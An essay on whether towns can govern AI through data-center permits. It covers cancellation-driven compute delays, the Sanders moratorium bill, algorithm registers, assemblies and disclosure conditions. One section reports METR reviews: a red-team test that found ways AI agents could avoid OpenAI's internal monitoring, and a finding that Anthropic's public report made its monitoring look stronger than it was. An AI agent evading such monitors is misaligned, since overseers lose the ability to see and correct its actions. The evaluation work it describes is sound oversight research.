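Memphis shows how little a local decision about housing a data center affects the AI that runs there. Residents fought over the gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data center, but an air permit for turbines does not depend on whose models use the electricity. The research group Epoch AI now lists the site's owner as SpaceXAI, xAI's successor, and its user as Anthropic, a rival AI developer.

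A council could try to use a data center's permit conditions to restrict the models trained there, for example by forbidding the training of any model above a certain size. A court might well reject this, because zoning conditions normally have to address the effects of the land use. The council would also struggle to enforce it. Inspectors can measure noise at the fence, but they can't tell from outside what the chips are computing. The company could also move a training run to another state without moving any equipment.

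Refusing a data center doesn't stop people in town from using the models either. Chandler's residents could still use the same chatbots after their council's vote, and an employer there needs no city permit to screen job applicants with one. A city that wants some say over advanced AI would do better to set rules for its own staff, as councils did with the police bans. Such rules apply wherever the computers are, though they don't bind private employers.

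### How much do siting fights slow AI?

Blocking enough data centers could in principle slow AI everywhere by limiting computing power. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counted at least $260 billion of US projects that developers canceled this year after sustained local opposition, about half of it in the third quarter. Its third-quarter figure is twice the one by Relae that McLaren reported, so any estimate based on this count is rough.

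According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to its November 2026 estimate. If opposition removes a share *s* of total capacity, the delay is the time needed to make up the loss at the 2.6-fold rate, or ln(1/(1 − *s*)) / ln(2.6) years.

To estimate *s*, the canceled projects need a total to compare them with. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* gives about $3 trillion for US projects due to start construction from 2026 through 2030. The $260 billion is about 9% of that. If the world's AI computing power ended up 9% lower as a result, it would reach any given level about five weeks late. Other assumptions give different answers:

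| Assumption about the canceled projects | Computing power lost | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers rebuild half of them elsewhere | 4% | 17 days |
| All are lost for good | 9% | 35 days |
| All are lost, and the true value is two-thirds higher | 14% | 60 days |
| All are lost, and all the money would have been spent in 2026 | 20% | 85 days |

The third row adjusts for Heatmap News' finding that only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. The last row compares the $260 billion with the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expected to spend this year, which gives a third of the year's new capacity. New capacity is about 62% of the total when the total grows 2.6-fold. The figure in this row is almost certainly too high, because a large campus takes years to build and fill.

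Most of the other assumptions also exaggerate the delay. The calculation assumes that every canceled project was an AI data center that would otherwise have opened, and it applies an American loss to the whole world. It also assumes that a dollar buys the same computing power in every project. Epoch AI estimates that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over the same year, and at that rate the delay would be about 22 days instead of 35.

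The 25 data center projects canceled in 2025 would have drawn at least 4.7 gigawatts, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). That is nearly half of the roughly 10 gigawatts that all the chips tracked in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* would draw, before counting cooling and other overheads, but about 4% of the 106 gigawatts that BloombergNEF forecasts for US data centers in 2035. The canceled sites would have opened over several years, so a fair estimate of the share lies between the two.

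Local opposition is also only one of several limits on construction. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (February 2026) reported that as many as half of the world's data center projects due to open in 2026 could be late because of power constraints, grid equipment shortages and opposition. Developers canceled 266 gigawatts of planned US power generation in 2025, about a quarter of the country's existing capacity, according to Bisnow's *Nearly 2,000 U.S. Power Projects Nixed This Year* (2025). If chips or electricity are scarcer than sites, a town's refusal mostly frees those resources for another site and could cause almost no overall delay. Opposition to power lines and gas turbines might have a larger effect than opposition to the data centers themselves, but that effect wouldn't be included in counts of canceled data centers.

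The effect on the most capable models is probably smaller still. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power does not go to frontier AI, the leading companies' most advanced work. Andy Masley, a blogger who writes about AI's environmental effects, estimates that frontier training happens at perhaps a dozen campuses and knows of no local refusal that has stopped one. Companies short of capacity could keep training new models and make customers wait or pay more. They would have less revenue to spend on training, but investors have so far been willing to cover the difference.

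State governments could do more than towns. In August 2026, Texas froze approvals for data centers seeking grid connections until it completes an audit, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026). New York has paused environmental permits for up to a year for data centers using at least 50 megawatts. But Masley cites computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's estimate that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI by only about five to ten hours. A ban in Texas would presumably cause a longer delay than one in a state with few data centers, though projects could still go elsewhere.

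### Data center limits as AI policy

Some politicians want to use data centers to force Congress to regulate AI models. Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers nationwide until Congress passes laws that, among other things, require the federal government to review and approve AI products before their release and let affected communities approve or reject each data center. The bill's findings cite the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity.

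To keep companies from building abroad instead, the bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws.

*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, says the bill aims to slow AI "to give democracy a chance to catch up". Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June 2026. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that House members Jim McGovern and Chellie Pingree and two newly elected Democrats called for a moratorium on 17 November at an event hosted by the campaign group Food & Water Watch. Pingree talked about energy prices, air and water. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* also supports a federal pause and proposes wording that would let states and towns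 keep stricter rules.

A data center moratorium had few supporters in Congress in early July (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*). Later that month, Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, threatened one if his party won the House (Siegel, 2026, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*). Democrats have since won the House. The committee's current chairman, Brett Guthrie, remains firmly opposed (Patteson and Merino, 2026, *Daily on Energy*). President Trump would probably veto a moratorium bill, since his administration has pushed for more data centers.

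Masley shares Sanders's worry about advanced AI but thinks data centers are the wrong target. He argues that anything short of a national moratorium with strong export controls would barely slow progress. He also fears that voters will see a ban on buildings as the toughest position on AI, leaving less support for rules on the models themselves. He acknowledges that he is unsure of this, and a politician could support both the ban and the rules. But he points to a Heatmap poll in which very few opponents of data centers cited AI safety when asked to explain their opposition in their own words.

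That poll result is a problem for anyone counting on local opposition to restrain advanced AI. If a company satisfies the neighbors by offering air cooling, quieter fans and a promise to pay for its own power lines, the data center opens without any change in how safe the models are. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* adds that some opponents of the industry fear human extinction, while others dismiss that fear as industry hype.

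Shakeel Hashim, in *AI populism's safety problem*, also thinks the coalition looks shaky, but he doubts that experts could win strong rules without popular anger behind them. Pallone's threat gives this view some support, because he made it to get guardrails on AI and it would not have been credible if voters had been indifferent to data centers. So local opposition may affect AI policy more through Congress than through the computing power it blocks.

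Others on the left and in policy want to move on to governing AI directly. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) calls blocking data centers a "tempting shortcut", and the think tank Brookings argues that moratoriums are no substitute for oversight. Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) treats the opposition as a starting point, to be followed by state regulation, a tax on AI computation and publicly controlled AI.

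Others object that the limits would do damage. The Washington Examiner's *We’ve seen the data center hysterics before* argues that stopping construction would end the AI boom and eliminate hundreds of thousands of jobs. Donald Kimball (2026), of the Washington Policy Center, says a moratorium would hand China "a free win without even competing". Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* makes a narrower criticism of the export ban. It accepts that export controls help the United States keep its lead for now, but predicts that they will push other countries toward making their own chips. It argues for using the leverage from export controls to secure agreements on AI safety rather than to pursue American labor and environmental goals.

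These objections are serious when applied to a national halt, but weak when applied to a town's refusal. A delay of about five weeks, and probably less, would not erase the country's lead over China or end a boom. But if the delay is that short, local refusals alone will not provide much more time to make AI safe.

### What a town would need to judge a frontier model

If a state gave towns the power to approve the models that run in their data centers, a council would need access to the model and the company's records, and people able to interpret them. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published two reviews in October 2026 that show how hard this work is even for specialists.

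In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, METR described a three-week test of how OpenAI monitors the AI agents it uses internally. Two researchers, one of them from the research group Redwood Research, had deep access to the system and found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. They also learned that when the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all such runs for its most capable models. The test shows that outside testers with enough access can find gaps that a company then fixes.

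The other review examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A council relying on the published documents would have got too favorable an impression of that monitoring.

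Towns could hire evaluators, but few people can do this work, and hundreds of councils would be paying them to examine the same handful of models. National governments are better placed to do it once for everyone, and they have powers to act on the results that zoning boards lack. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

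Cities can still judge whether a model suits a particular job in their own offices, which is much easier because staff can test it on real cases and keep a person in charge of the decision. Cities can also share the work through groups like the GovAI Coalition, which San José started in 2023. The coalition gives public agencies a standard form on which vendors describe how their AI products were built and tested. The form relies on vendors to answer honestly, but its questions are better than those a small town could write alone.

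### Registers, assemblies and disclosure conditions

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers of their algorithms in September 2020. Each entry explains in plain language what a system does, what data it uses and how people oversee it. Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen, in *Dutch Comfort* (2021), pointed out that the registers covered only a limited number of systems and warned of "ethics theater". A register helps a resident who already suspects that an algorithm affected a decision, but it gives nobody the power to stop the system. It also leaves out the chatbots that residents and businesses use on their own.

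Amsterdam later went well beyond a register when it built Smart Check, a program to flag welfare applications for investigation. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) reports that the city tested the program for bias and consulted a council that included benefit recipients, who opposed the program. The city still piloted it on real applications, but dropped it after the pilot showed new biases. The recipients had no veto, and the test results probably did more than their objections to end the program. Amsterdam could run the test and act on the result because it owned the system, whereas cities rarely own frontier models.

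Citizens' assemblies and juries address the shortage of expertise differently, by giving a small group of residents, usually chosen partly by lot, time to question experts. In 2019, two juries of 18 people met in England to consider whether AI should be accurate or explainable when it can't be both. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) reports that the jurors generally preferred accuracy for medical decisions such as diagnosing a stroke, but gave explanations more weight in hiring and criminal justice. Ordinary people can evidently make careful distinctions about AI if they have several days and good advice. Selection by lot also avoids much of the bias toward older people and homeowners found at planning meetings.

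An assembly's recommendations matter only if somebody with power has to respond to them. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate assembly "without filter", then rejected some, and the government weakened others. The members later rated the government's treatment of their proposals 3.3 out of 10 on average. A city could avoid that outcome by asking an assembly about something the city controls, such as which decisions its staff may never leave to AI, and by committing its council to vote publicly on each recommendation. The city doesn't control whether a company releases its next model, so an assembly asked about that could only write to the company.

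Disclosure as a permit condition suits data centers better, because a town already has the power to attach conditions. The Dalles, Oregon, which had no such condition, went to court to stop The Oregonian, a newspaper, from learning how much water Google's data centers used, arguing that the figures were a trade secret. The city gave up in December 2022, after more than a year, and residents learned that Google was using over a quarter of the city's water. A condition requiring annual figures would have made the lawsuit unnecessary. Disclosure let residents debate the next expansion with the right number, though it did not reduce the water use.

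Sanders's bill would require similar information nationwide. The Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on each AI data center's water, electricity, emissions, noise and land agreements, and could make future permits depend on compliance. The required information does not include whose models run at a site or whether the site is used to train new ones.

A town could ask for those two facts, along with notice when the main user changes, as Colossus's did. Companies may object that this would reveal business plans or help attackers, although Epoch AI already publishes the users of some of the largest sites. A council might have more success putting the terms in a voluntary agreement than imposing them through zoning. Residents would then know which company's safety record to look up and which state or federal regulator to call, though not whether a model is safe.
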